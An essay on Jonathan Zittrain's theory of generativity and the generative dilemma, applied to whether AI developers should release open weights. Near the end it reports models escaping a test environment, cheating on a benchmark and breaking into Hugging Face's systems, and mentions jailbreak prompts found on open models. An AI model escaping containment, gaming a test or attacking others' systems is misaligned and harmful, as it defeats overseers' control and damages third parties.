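# Zittrain's generativity and the generative dilemma in the debate over open-weight AI

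## What Zittrain means by generativity

Generativity, a concept from internet law, is a technology's capacity to give rise to uses its makers never planned, because many different people can build on it without asking permission. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain set out the idea in an article, *The Generative Internet* (2006), and then in a book, *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). The theory also describes a generative dilemma, in which the openness that makes such a technology valuable also allows abuse, and the obvious remedies for the abuse remove the openness. People now make similar arguments about whether AI developers should publish their models for anyone to download and alter, though few cite Zittrain.

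### Why the PC and the internet won

Zittrain's concept began as an explanation of why the personal computer and the internet prevailed over better-funded rivals. In *Battle of the Boxes*, the first chapter of his book, Zittrain (2008) describes what a business could get before the PC. One option was to lease an IBM mainframe by the month. The lease covered hardware, software, maintenance and training, so the business had to negotiate every improvement with IBM. The other was to buy an appliance such as the Friden Flexowriter, a typewriter that stored text as holes in a paper tape and could retype it. Staff could do mail merges by cutting and pasting the tape, but nobody could reprogram the machine.

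People could own the hobbyist PC of the late 1970s like a typewriter and reprogram it like a mainframe. Its makers sold little more than a processor in a box and left most of the uses to others. According to an article on Harvard Law School's website, two outsiders, Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston, invented the first digital spreadsheet, VisiCalc, within two years of the Apple II's launch. Dedicated word processors could not keep up because they did the same job for as long as they lasted, while a PC owner who wanted better word processing could replace the software and keep the machine.

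Networks followed the same pattern. CompuServe was a dial-up online service that by 1983 offered news, chat, e-mail and simple multiplayer games. Zittrain (2008) writes in *Battle of the Networks* that outsiders needed CompuServe's approval to add a new service. Between 1984 and 1994 CompuServe grew from 100,000 subscribers to almost two million, but its core functions hardly changed.

The internet had no such gatekeeper, and open PCs gave people a way to connect to it. Windows machines at first lacked the necessary software, and no major company hurried to supply it. Peter Tattam, who worked in the psychology department of the University of Tasmania, wrote and distributed the missing program, Trumpet Winsock. Microsoft later bundled the same function with Windows 95.

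This argument rests on a few contests that nobody can rerun. Zittrain (2008), in *The Generative Pattern*, concedes that AT&T might eventually have invented the answering machine on its own, though the stagnation of the closed rivals suggests otherwise. Openness also had help from the US telephone regulator, which had to force AT&T to let other people's devices onto its network. Without that ruling, the modem would have spread only if AT&T allowed it.

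### Two definitions and five features

In 2006, Zittrain defined generativity as a technology's "overall capacity to produce unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences." In *The Generative Pattern* (2008), he defined it as a system's capacity "to produce unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions from broad and varied audiences."

The important new word is probably "unfiltered". The first definition describes who contributes, and the second adds that nobody vets their contributions beforehand. The second definition also drops the requirement that contributors be uncoordinated. It replaces "technology" with "system", so it covers users' habits as well as the machine, including whether users see themselves as contributors or consumers.

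Zittrain's change from "unprompted" to "unanticipated" altered what he meant by generativity, as his treatment of the Swiss Army knife shows. In 2006 he considered it more generative than an ordinary knife because it did more things. In 2008 he rated it lower because many of its tools are highly specialised and he now emphasised uses that nobody foresaw when the thing was made.

Zittrain breaks generativity down into four features in the article and five in the book. One of them, leverage, is how much easier a tool makes a hard job. An airplane has a lot of leverage for moving people, a band saw for cutting, and a sheet of paper for holding written language. A PC's operating system has leverage because it handles chores that programmers would otherwise have to code, which helps virus writers as much as anyone else.

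Adaptability matters too, because many tools have leverage for only one job. A plowshare helps plant many kinds of seed but loses its advantage in other tasks, such as holding a door open. An airplane can carry passengers, dust crops or drop bombs, but Zittrain reckons that one could count its kinds of uses on two hands. Paper meant for writing can also wrap fish. Electricity and plastic are very adaptable.

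Ease of mastery covers both using a thing and changing it. Children learn to draw on paper and fold it into toy planes before they start school, while a real airplane is hard to fly or modify, and dangerous to modify badly. Zittrain argues that many people learn to program a PC, often without formal training, even though it is not easy for everyone.

Accessibility is whether people can get the technology and the tools and information they need to master it. Price, taxes, regulation and a maker's secrecy are all barriers. Paper and plowshares are easy to get, airplanes are hard to get, and cars are in between because they are expensive and the government can take away a driver's licence.

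Transferability, which Zittrain added in 2008, is how easily one person's improvement reaches other people, especially those with less skill. The counterexample is Radio Shack's old 75-in-1 Electronic Project Kit, a toy board of components that a child could wire up as a radio, a doorbell or a lie detector. If a child invented a seventy-sixth device, the owner of another kit had to redo all the wiring by hand, whereas a program can spread to tens of millions of PCs in moments. The 2006 article had already mentioned uses that are "easy to distribute" without making this a separate feature, and the 2008 chapter still refers in one place to "four factors".

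Zittrain gives no formula, but the features combine more like factors in a product than terms in a sum, so a technology that is very weak in one is not very generative even if it is strong in the others. Lego bricks are easy to master and highly adaptable, but they have almost no leverage. Even a skilled builder ends up with a small pile of plastic, so Lego remains mostly a toy. Wood and a saw have leverage and adaptability, but most people cannot get beyond a birdhouse to a boat or a deck, and those who can build a boat have no easy way to pass it on.

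Zittrain makes an exception for systems that are hard to master but easy to obtain, which can still be generative if a small and varied group of experts shares its work with everyone else. The PC fits that description fairly well, since most owners never wrote any code.

Zittrain calls non-generative tools "sterile", but his theory does not rank them lower for every purpose. A Swiss Army knife is ideal on a camping trip, where luggage space is short, but at home a separate knife and pair of scissors work better. An appliance is often easier to learn, and its designer can anticipate misuse and guard against it. Zittrain also imagines a highly generative chemistry set for children, which would become more dangerous to the child and the neighbourhood as its powers grew. On this account, information technology might deserve more room for experiment than chemistry because its misuse is less likely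 to cause physical harm. That claim is about the technology of 2008, and the case for tolerating openness depends on it more than is apparent from the definition of generativity.

### Why generative does not mean open source

Free software, as the programmer Richard Stallman defines it, is software that everyone is free to run, study, change and share, including in modified form. Generativity overlaps with this but has different criteria. Windows was not free software, because Microsoft kept the source code private, but it was highly generative. Its programming interfaces let outsiders change nearly anything a PC did, and anyone could write a Windows program and share it with anyone else without Microsoft's approval.

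TiVo, a digital video recorder, is the reverse case. It runs on Linux, free software whose code anyone may read, but the device will run almost nothing except the code that TiVo designates. Zittrain (2008), in *After the Stall*, uses TiVo to show that free software can end up locked inside an appliance. Generativity depends on who can run new code on a machine and distribute that code to others, so permission to read the existing code does not make a machine generative.

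Engineers often draw the internet's design as an hourglass. The wide bottom holds the physical carriers, such as cables and radio links, and the top holds applications such as e-mail and the web. The Internet Protocol sits in the narrow middle. It is a deliberately simple set of rules for moving packets of data, and it depends very little on what lies above or below, so outsiders could add wireless access without changing the protocol. Zittrain sees a similar shape in the PC, with the operating system in the middle, cheap hardware below and everyone's applications above.

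Openness at one layer often supports generativity at the layer above it, but a layer can be generative even when the one below is not. CompuServe's message boards were generative for conversation, since subscribers could post without prior screening, while the software underneath did not change.

### Objections to the concept

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, reviewed the book for the Internet Governance Project. Mueller admired its account of the dilemma but told readers they could probably skip the chapter that defines generativity. Mueller complained that the chapter sometimes treats generativity as a property of tools, with a table on the merits of hammers and duct tape, and sometimes as a property of the relations between tools and people. The remaining idea, that users control what runs on their PCs, hardly needs a new word.

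Mueller's deeper objection is that generativity is an outcome. Mueller argues that minds are generative, and that politics, economics and historical accident mostly determine how much freedom they have. Mueller points to North Korea's radios, which receive only official broadcasts and which Zittrain cites as an extreme case of locked-down design. Mueller attributes them to one-party dictatorship, a problem that better radio design would not fix. Mueller concludes that generativity is too vague for policymakers to aim at or weigh against other values.

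Part of this criticism is right. The definition does name a result, so anyone who calls the PC generative because it produced so much change cannot then use generativity to explain that change. The criticism applies less to the five features, because an observer could have checked most of them in advance. In 1984 it was already clear that newcomers needed permission from CompuServe, while PC programmers could work without anyone's approval. But the features do not explain why some systems stay open. On that point Zittrain's own history supports Mueller, since the telephone network opened only after regulators and courts intervened.

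The charge of vagueness is harder to dismiss because admirers make it too. Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010), in *Dr. Generative*, call generativity the best theory yet of what makes the internet special, but say Zittrain never provides a way to measure it. He rarely mentions the five features after the chapter that introduces them. They judge that Google Docs, the online office suite, does well on all five, yet Zittrain's complaint about Google Maps, that Google controls it centrally, would apply equally to Google Docs. His complaint must therefore rest on something other than the five features.

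Their main amendment is that no system is generative at every layer, for every user, forever. Even the Apple II, Zittrain's central example, had less open hardware than earlier hobby computers, which came as parts that buyers had to solder together. Apple sold an assembled machine with fixed hardware, which let far more people write software.

Programming languages involve the same trade-off. C lets a programmer write to almost any part of a computer's memory, which makes it powerful but is also a common source of the bugs that viruses exploit. Java gives up some of that power for safety. So Grimmelmann and Ohm would judge the whole ecosystem, across layers, devices and time. On this view, a closed online game does no harm to the open internet beneath it, and a sealed wristwatch is not a concern if its owner also has a PC.

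This seems right and does little damage to Zittrain's theory, but it changes the question. "Is it generative?" can't be usefully answered until someone specifies the layer, the users and the period. The amended standard, "generative enough", also lacks a threshold. Grimmelmann and Ohm say that the judgement will always depend on the facts of the case. That is honest, but it leaves a regulator not much better off than Mueller did.

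The law professor David Post comes closest to a defence. In *The Theory of Generativity*, Post (2010) asks why this network, of all the possible ones, took over the world. He answers that it became "the Internet" because it grew so fast and so large, and that it grew in substantial part because it was generative. He concludes that generativity is part of the present internet's nature. This is a reply to Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, who held that the internet has no nature, only a design that people chose and could choose differently. Post agrees that they could, just as gardeners can redirect plants even though it is in a plant's nature to grow towards the light. If Post is right, generativity is a cause and Mueller is at least half wrong, although Post's evidence is a single network that succeeded.

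By late 2009 Apple's App Store offered more than 100,000 apps, which the libertarian critic Adam Thierer took as evidence that closed platforms innovate well. Post replies that the number of apps is the wrong measure, because Apple approves each one and would be unlikely to approve a tool for getting around China's internet censorship. A closed platform may produce many good things and still rule out changes that nobody controls. Post disagrees with Zittrain only about the forecast that generative systems cannot sustain themselves once abuse sets in, and doubts that anyone could know this.

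In AI, a model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what it does. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its training data and code are public. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. The "generative" in "generative AI" means only that a model produces text, images or other content, and the resemblance to Zittrain's term is coincidental.

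## How openness leads to abuse and then to lockdown

The generative dilemma that Zittrain (2008) describes in *Cybersecurity and the Generative Dilemma* begins with an open system's success. The system's makers leave it unfinished and trust the public to find good uses for it. When the public does, more people join, including many who cannot look after a computer and some who want to exploit them. Abuse grows and does more damage, because a family or an office can lose years of letters and records in a crash that would have amused a hobbyist. Users begin to prefer safety, and manufacturers and regulators provide it through lockdown. They replace or redesign the open system so that a gatekeeper decides what may run on it.

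### A toy whistle and a worm

In the 1970s AT&T's long-distance telephone network used a tone of 2,600 hertz to mark a line as idle. A toy whistle that came in boxes of Cap'n Crunch cereal made that tone if the user covered one of its holes. Callers could dial a toll-free number, blow the whistle to clear the line without disconnecting it, and then dial an ordinary number without paying. AT&T fixed the problem by moving its control signals off the channel that carried speech, so callers could no longer operate the network by making sounds into a telephone.

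AT&T could do this because it ran the whole network, and the change took away nothing customers wanted, since they only wanted to talk. CompuServe was similarly protected because subscribers' computers exchanged data, but not programs, with its mainframes, so a malicious program could not spread from one subscriber to the next.

The internet uses the same channels for communication and control, so the connection that delivers a news page can also deliver a new word processor or a virus. No single owner could order the two separated. Separating them would also have stopped people from installing software remotely, which was much of the reason to connect a PC at all. Zittrain thinks this drawback mattered more than the lack of an owner.

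Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, demonstrated the weakness on 2 November 1988 by releasing a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It got in through a flaw in a common e-mail program or by guessing passwords from a list of 432 popular ones. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, government offices and research centres. Within a day the worm had infected an estimated 5 to 10 percent of them, or 3,000 to 6,000. Zittrain's 2006 article gives a wider range, from 1,000 to 6,000.

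Morris said he had only wanted to count the computers on the internet, and analysis of the code supported his account, since the worm had no instructions to damage anything. But the code was buggy, and copies multiplied until some machines slowed almost to a halt. If Morris had written it properly, administrators might not have noticed it for months.

The response was mild. The Defense Department paid for a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC, to circulate warnings about such threats. Cornell's inquiry blamed Morris alone, and the engineers who write the internet's standards called for better ethics among newcomers. A court gave Morris three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and he later became a professor at MIT. Zittrain found no sign in the records that anyone had considered redesigning the network. He doesn't much blame the people involved,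 because a redesign would have been far out of proportion to the threat they saw at the time.

### Why the harm stayed low and then rose

By July 2006 the internet had more than 439 million computers, and few incidents since 1988 had been truly disruptive. Zittrain credits three restraints, all of which he thinks had weakened by then. One was an ethic among hackers against destruction. Most viruses of the 1990s only spread. The Lovebug worm of May 2000, which overwrote people's documents and music with copies of itself, was a rare exception. Such an ethic works in a small community, but it weakened once anyone with a connection could join.

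Professional administrators also helped by looking after most of the connected computers, installing security fixes and carrying beepers in case of a break-in. When consumers arrived in the mid-1990s, they connected by dial-up for short periods, which gave attackers little time to find them. By July 2004 more American consumers had broadband than dial-up, so their PCs could be online all day with nobody watching. A study in December 2005 found that 81 percent of home computers lacked basic protection such as up-to-date antivirus software.

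The most important change was probably that people began to make money from bad code. Zittrain compares early viruses to graffiti, which nobody has a financial reason to produce. Criminals then learned to hijack PCs and join them into botnets, groups of infected machines that can be controlled remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. They used botnets to send spam and to extort money from websites by flooding them with traffic. The going rate for such an attack was reputedly $50,000 a day. In 2003 a researcher connected a PC set up to look like a badly configured machine, and spammers found it in under ten hours. Within about three days they had tried to send 229,468 different messages through it.

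Nobody knew how many machines the botnets controlled. The security firm Symantec counted 6.7 million active bots in one scan, while another estimate put the total at 100 to 150 million, or a quarter of all the computers on the internet in early 2007. The figures differ partly because infected machines aren't all active at once. The speed of infection is better documented. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 120,000 servers, 90 percent of the type it attacked, in ten minutes according to Zittrain's book and fifteen according to his 2006 article.

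These figures are good evidence that infection had become fast, common and profitable, but weaker evidence about how destructive it was. Zittrain's example of a restrained virus, Mydoom, dates from 2004, when the old ethic had supposedly faded. Criminals also have a reason to hold back, because a botnet's operator gains nothing by wrecking the machines in it. Paul Ohm, who later co-wrote *Dr. Generative*, had warned that fear of a few dangerous hackers could lead to overbroad policy, even though many breaches come from stolen laptops and poor business practices. Zittrain grants the risk of overreaction but still thinks the data show a grave problem.

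Users often let the bad code in themselves, so better-built software would not have solved the problem. KaZaA, a popular file-sharing program, came with extras that most people could not remove, although its makers advertised it as free of spyware. VNC, a free program for controlling one computer from another, is useful or malicious depending on whether the owner knows it is there. Zittrain used VNC, and one day his mouse began moving on its own while commands appeared on the screen. A flaw in the program had let a stranger in, and Zittrain unplugged the machine. Antivirus software is poor at catching programs like these because the harm depends on what people know and intend.

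### Who would close the system

In 2006 Zittrain named three groups that might want a less open system: regulators, established technology firms and consumers. Regulators were under pressure from publishers, whose works people were copying over file-sharing networks, but they had mostly held back, at first because few people wanted to disturb a boom. In his account, consumers have the deciding influence because they buy the machines and many of them vote. If they came to want locked-down technology, regulators and established firms could get the restrictions they had failed to get alone. In 2002, for example, US lawmakers proposed a bill that would have forced makers of digital devices and software to build in restrictions on copying. It did not pass, but Zittrain thought the market was moving toward similar restrictions, partly because consumers wanted security.

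Lockdown could take two forms. In one, people replace the PC with appliances such as games consoles, mobile phones and TiVo recorders. Many of these are tethered appliances, meaning that their makers can monitor and change them after the sale but outsiders cannot freely reprogram them. Just before the 2001 Super Bowl, the satellite broadcaster DirecTV used its tether to disable the smartcards of customers who had hacked their receivers.

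Appliance makers can also have a commercial reason to keep outsiders out. Microsoft lost money on every Xbox 360 console and recovered it from the sale of games, so it required other companies to get a licence to sell games for the console and to share their profits. It had the opposite incentive with Windows, because every useful program outsiders wrote made Windows more valuable.

The other form of lockdown keeps the PC but lets it run only approved code. Zittrain argues that warnings before an unfamiliar program runs do little good, because most users cannot tell good software from bad. The natural next step is for the operating system's maker to test programs and, by default, block any it has not approved. A milder version would confine unapproved programs to a "sandbox", where they could perform only minimal tasks. But this would also restrict useful programs such as Skype, the internet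 telephone program, which needs access to a user's files to send them, and somebody would still have to decide which programs to let out.

Either way, people would lose the PC as what Zittrain calls a safety valve. If TiVo restricts recordings too tightly, viewers can switch to MythTV, a program that records television on a PC. If mobile calls cost too much, callers can use Skype. These alternatives limit how restrictive an appliance maker can be, even for customers who never use them. But people buy a PC to do certain jobs, not as insurance against appliance makers. If it does those jobs badly, they will reasonably choose something safer, although everyone then loses some protection. Zittrain also expects buyers to undervalue inventions that don't exist yet, which makes the move away from PCs partly a market failure.

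Zittrain describes two possible triggers for lockdown. One is a "watershed" event, such as a worm that infects web servers and the browsers of people who visit them, spreads for a day or two, and then erases every infected hard drive at midnight. Some airlines would be unable to check in passengers, and employers would be unable to pay wages. He calls this plausible but says it would take an unusual attacker, since terrorists want spectacle and thieves prefer to go unnoticed. In an essay for Boston Review, he judged it more likely that crashes, pop-up windows and unremovable programs would gradually wear down people's patience.

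### Red PCs, green PCs and shared monitoring

Zittrain (2008), in *Stopping the Future of the Internet*, looks for ways to reduce the abuse without handing control to a gatekeeper. One proposal uses software to split a PC into two virtual machines, green and red, that behave like separate computers. The green machine would hold tax returns, work documents and reliable programs. The red one would run anything, and a reset button would return it to a safe state if an experiment went wrong.

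Zittrain raises most of the objections himself. Someone has to decide which programs count as green, and users who could sort them correctly would need the division less. People also want their programs to share files, such as when attaching a document to an e-mail, and separating the machines makes that harder. In 2006 he had also written that employers might allow only green PCs, which would shrink the audience for new software.

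The most serious objection is probably that an infected red PC can still send spam and attack other people's machines. Botnets do much of their harm to strangers, and a design that mainly protects the owner does little to prevent that harm. Zittrain claims only that the design would buy time.

Zittrain also wants users to monitor code together. Volunteers would install a small program, Herdict, that reports what code their PCs run and how often they crash or show pop-ups. Someone deciding whether to run an unfamiliar program could then see how many other people run it, how long it has existed and whether experts vouch for it. He compares this to a neighbourhood watch. The PC's owner still decides what to run, but cautious users who wait for other people's results depend on someone less cautious to try the program first.

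A related project, StopBadware, had more visible effects. From 2006 Google worked with it to put warnings beside search results for websites that contained malicious code. Hackers had altered one of these sites, the fleece jacket shop chuckroast.com, so that it infected visitors' computers. Its traffic plummeted and its owner became anxious to fix it. Requests for review from sites like this swamped the StopBadware researchers. Zittrain admits in Boston Review that this is rough justice. The warnings also worked because one large company put them where people would see them, so this communal remedy relied partly on a gatekeeper's power, even though visitors could still click through. Zittrain would even let internet providers filter out viruses. Grimmelmann and Ohm complain that he never quite admits that his preferred remedies sacrifice some generativity too.

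### The iPhone as a test

Zittrain used the iPhone as his main example of the lockdown he predicted. When Steve Jobs introduced it in January 2007, outsiders could not add programs to it, and Apple later disabled some phones whose owners had altered them. Jobs cited reliability: "You don't want your phone to be like a PC." He warned that a few added programs might leave an owner unable to make a call. In Boston Review, Zittrain called the phone the opposite of the Apple II.

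As Grimmelmann and Ohm point out, the iPhone was closed to outside developers' programs for only a year and twelve days. It went on sale on 29 June 2007, and Apple opened the App Store to offer those programs on 11 July 2008. By January 2010, owners had downloaded three billion apps.

Libertarian critics had doubted the forecast from the start. Adam Thierer, writing on the Technology Liberation Front blog in March 2008, expected open and closed devices to exist side by side. Timothy Lee argued on the website Techdirt that it made no sense to treat the iPhone as a threat to generativity. Grimmelmann and Ohm illustrate the critics' point with toasters, which have not replaced pots and pans in most kitchens.

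They also defend the iPhone on the grounds that outsiders' programs made it adaptable enough to replace many appliances, including cameras, satellite-navigation units and e-book readers. They recall that, shortly before the phone went on sale, Jobs told developers to write web pages for it instead of programs, and an audience that had been cheering fell silent. Apple was already working on the tools for real programs. A maker that shuts out programmers gives up whatever they would have added to the product. Zittrain had recognised this commercial reason for openness in the case of Windows, but he seems to have underrated it for appliances.

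The App Store was still much less open than a PC. Apple vetted every program and could remotely disable one that a customer had already installed. It rejected a dictionary for containing swear words, and the US telecommunications regulator opened an investigation after Google's telephone app, Google Voice, failed to get in. Apple also rejected an app by the political cartoonist Mark Fiore because it ridiculed public figures. Apple later reconsidered, but Fiore, who had won a Pulitzer Prize, asked what would happen to someone who was making a better app but hadn't won a Pulitzer.

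This is close to the approved-code PC that Zittrain described in 2006. He suggested that the maker of an operating system could test outsiders' programs, block any it didn't approve and perhaps charge a fee. So he was roughly right about the form control would take but, at least by 2010, too pessimistic about how much people would build under it.

It is harder to tell whether he was right about the cause. Jobs's remark fits Zittrain's account, since Jobs was promising reliability to people frustrated with unreliable PCs. But buyers also liked the phone's design, and sales figures don't show whether they bought it because they feared bad code or because they admired the touchscreen. The slow-attrition forecast is similarly hard to test, because almost any popular closed device would seem to confirm it.

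Grimmelmann and Ohm take no position on Zittrain's long-run forecast, but they object that he conflates tethering with closure. A PC that updates itself automatically is tethered, yet its owner can still program it, while most satellite-navigation units are closed but not tethered. Amazon once remotely deleted copies of *1984* from customers' Kindle e-readers. Grimmelmann and Ohm think the case against this kind of remote control rests on values such as dignity and freedom from coercion, which generativity does not cover.

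In 2010 customers who disliked Apple's restrictions still had alternatives. Apple assumed that buyers of its new iPad also owned an ordinary computer. Customers could also avoid some of the restrictions by choosing a different phone. At least five other companies, including Google with Android, had phone operating systems with app stores, and some let owners install programs from outside the official store.

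## The case for releasing weights

In an April 2026 interview, Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, Zittrain was asked how the early internet compares with AI today, and he spoke mostly about the internet. He called it an extremely unusual technology and thought that if history ran again, people would more likely get tended gardens like CompuServe. He thought the lack of gatekeepers was great, but that it upset established businesses such as music and created security risks for everyone. He also thinks AI is following the internet's path, since governments funded some of the early science and private companies then developed it. He takes no position on open weights.

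In late 2023, The Harvard Crimson asked Zittrain in a *Fifteen Questions* interview whether AI companies had stopped publishing their models for safety or for profit. He said he didn't know and was "bemused by people who think the answer is obvious." He said it might be a bad idea, on what he called a munitions view, for everybody to have a technology capable of great harm. But it could also be very bad if a few actors controlled that technology and everyone else could neither see inside it nor escape it. He described himself as "kind of all in on generativity", but added that even in his book he had allowed for exceptions, such as a technology that would help someone build a nuclear reactor in the backyard.

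People who use his theory to argue for open weights are therefore going further than he did in either interview.

### One model offered three ways

A company that trains a language model can offer it as a chatbot, an API that allows fine-tuning, or a file of weights to download. The table compares these three options on Zittrain's five features. The comparison applies his theory, but he did not make it.

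| Feature | Chatbot | API with fine-tuning | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | High | High | High, though a compressed copy may perform worse |
| Adaptability | Users can only give instructions | Users can build software around the model and fine-tune it within the provider's limits | Users can change anything, including what the model refuses to do |
| Ease of mastery | Very easy | Requires some programming | Hardest, since users must set up the model themselves |
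| Accessibility | Requires an account, which the provider can close | Requires an account and payment for each use | Requires nobody's approval, but does require a powerful enough computer |
| Transferability | Users can share their instructions | Users can share their software but not the fine-tuned model | Users can share the modified model itself |

Downloadable weights have no advantage in the first feature and are worse in the third. The case for them rests on the other three.

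On adaptability, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that some providers of hosted models allow fine-tuning, but usually with fewer methods, at a higher cost and within limits the provider sets. People who have the weights can also compress a model to fit a smaller machine, remove parts of it or study its inner workings.

Accessibility depends heavily on hardware. Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, has 7.3 billion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they take up less than 4 gigabytes and fit on a laptop. The version of Kimi that the Chinese company Moonshot released in mid-2026 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026). At half a byte each, those weights need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires specialised servers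 that hardly any household could afford.

People can rent such machines instead, though they then depend on somebody else's computer. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, noted in a filing to the US Commerce Department that many companies can host an open model and that a customer can move it from one to another (CDT, 2024).

The two differ most in transferability. As CDT also observed, a customer who fine-tunes a model through one provider's API can't take the result to another provider. That customer is a bit like the child with Radio Shack's electronics kit, who could tell a friend about a new device but couldn't hand over the wiring. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights can post the new version online for others to run or modify further.

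Releasing weights makes it cheap to build on other people's work. In early 2023 researchers fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama to make three chatbots. Training cost about $100 for Koala, about $300 for Vicuna and under $600 for Alpaca. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train the next generation, Llama 2, would have cost around $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices.

### What outsiders have done with open models

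A technology can score well on these features without anyone doing much with it, so the case also needs evidence of use. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, and chose 23 relevant to their questions. They then analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from the most discussed threads in those topics.

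Forum members wanted privacy, freedom from a provider's content rules, a chance to experiment, and models that would keep working the same way. They also made datasets, tests and software for running models, which other people used. Lee and colleagues connect this to the economist Eric von Hippel's idea of a user innovation network, in which people solve their own problems, share the solutions and can spread them cheaply. The idea resembles Zittrain's account of the PC. Members also complained about a steep learning curve and a confusing number of tools, and found closed models better at some things, including handling many languages.

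The study sampled enthusiasts in busy threads, and one researcher coded all the data. At least half of the participants left only one comment, so a small core wrote much of the discussion. That fits Zittrain's exception for systems that a few experts master for everyone else. But the study is better evidence of why enthusiasts want weights than of how far their work spreads.

Krikorian cites Mozilla's own report on open-source AI for figures on wider adoption. In that report, open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4 percent of the money, and 79 percent of developers build with them. Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, has two million open models. Mozilla campaigns for open source, and Krikorian doesn't explain how anyone measured "AI work". Even if the numbers are right, they measure popularity. Post's objection to counting iPhone apps applies here too,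 because what matters is whether people do things that a gatekeeper would not have thought of or allowed.

Releasing weights lets outside researchers adapt and study models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) describes researchers who adapted Llama 2 to Southeast Asian languages that the main commercial models served poorly. Other researchers used Vicuna to find prompts that defeat safety training, and could then try the same prompts on GPT-4, a closed model.

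According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so it used open models that it could run itself. The providers' rules may have been sensible for most customers, but they prevented the victim of a break-in from using the closed models to investigate it.

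### Withholding weights as lockdown

A hosted model resembles the tethered appliances that Zittrain worried about in 2008, although he doesn't draw this comparison in either interview. The provider can alter the model overnight, retire it or close a customer's account. Businesses told CDT that frequent changes to APIs, model versions and terms of service made it harder to keep their products stable and manage contracts with clients. Kapoor and colleagues add that scientists can't repeat an experiment on a model that its provider has retired. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the same version indefinitely.

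CDT used these points in March 2024 to argue against broad restrictions on open models, though it did not mention Zittrain. Its main precedent was open-source software, which most websites and phones depend on.

Technology companies made a similar case on 24 July 2026, while the US government was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. Their joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), first appeared with 25 names, though Krikorian gives the number as 35. By August, Microsoft's copy listed about 270, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a US ban or limit on open weights.

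The signatories argue that open weights protect customers from being tied to one provider and losing what they have built. They also say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them makes each one a point of failure. They concede that nobody can control weights after release, but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Like CDT, they appeal to the history of open-source software and don't mention Zittrain.

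Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Axios points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, describe Meta's release of Llama as partly an attempt to turn models into a cheap commodity, which would hurt rivals that charge for access. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells closed models. But Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models and signed anyway, so a company's business does not always predict its position.

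Self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to let outsiders write programs for Windows, and that didn't make the PC less generative. But a company can change its strategy. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who had championed open models, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source."

"Lockdown" also describes some restrictions better than others. Zittrain worried about the closing of systems that people could already build on. A company that has never released its weights hasn't closed anything, and is more like the maker of the Flexowriter typewriter. A law against publishing weights would be much closer to what he feared, because many developers already build on open models and would stop getting new ones.

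Such a law would also weaken a safety valve like the one Zittrain saw in the PC. Open models give dissatisfied users of hosted models an alternative, as they did for Hugging Face. Providers that know customers can leave have a reason to treat them better, which also helps people who never download a model.

### How much risk a release adds

Krikorian doubts that restrictions would prevent enough harm to justify these drawbacks. A provider can cut off only its own customers, and Krikorian argues that the dangerous people were never customers. Many of the companies that publish strong open models are also beyond the US government's reach.

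The argument about foreign companies is stronger than the one about customers, because providers of hosted models do catch some abusers and can then act. CDT's filing describes how ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, blocked a user who had faked Joe Biden's voice for robocalls. Microsoft adjusted its filters after people used its image generator to make fake sexual images of Taylor Swift.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more careful way to settle such disputes. They assess a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. An analyst first specifies the threat and who would carry it out, then establishes how much of this harm already happens and what defences exist. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties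 and assumptions.

They applied this test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six may still have been right, but they hadn't shown that open models increased the risk. The group also did its own preliminary analysis of two harms. It judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because defenders could use the same tools and the group knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully. It judged the risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or phone.

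CDT relied on the same approach for biological weapons. It cited an exercise by RAND, a research organisation, in which teams planned a biological attack with or without help from a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI's own study of GPT-4 found only mild improvements that were not statistically significant.

The conclusion about software flaws is outdated. It relied on a lack of evidence in early 2024, but by July 2026 OpenAI models had exploited a previously unknown flaw during the Hugging Face break-in. The biological studies tested models available by early 2024, so they are weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

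In a 2026 interview, the interviewer asked Zittrain about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company's researchers said could exploit critical flaws across much of the internet. He said that cybersecurity had never been solved and may not be solvable in practice, so what matters is how much attacks cost compared with defences. He added that governments might intervene more if Mythos or a successor left everyone exposed. This scenario is similar to the watershed event he once imagined for the PC.

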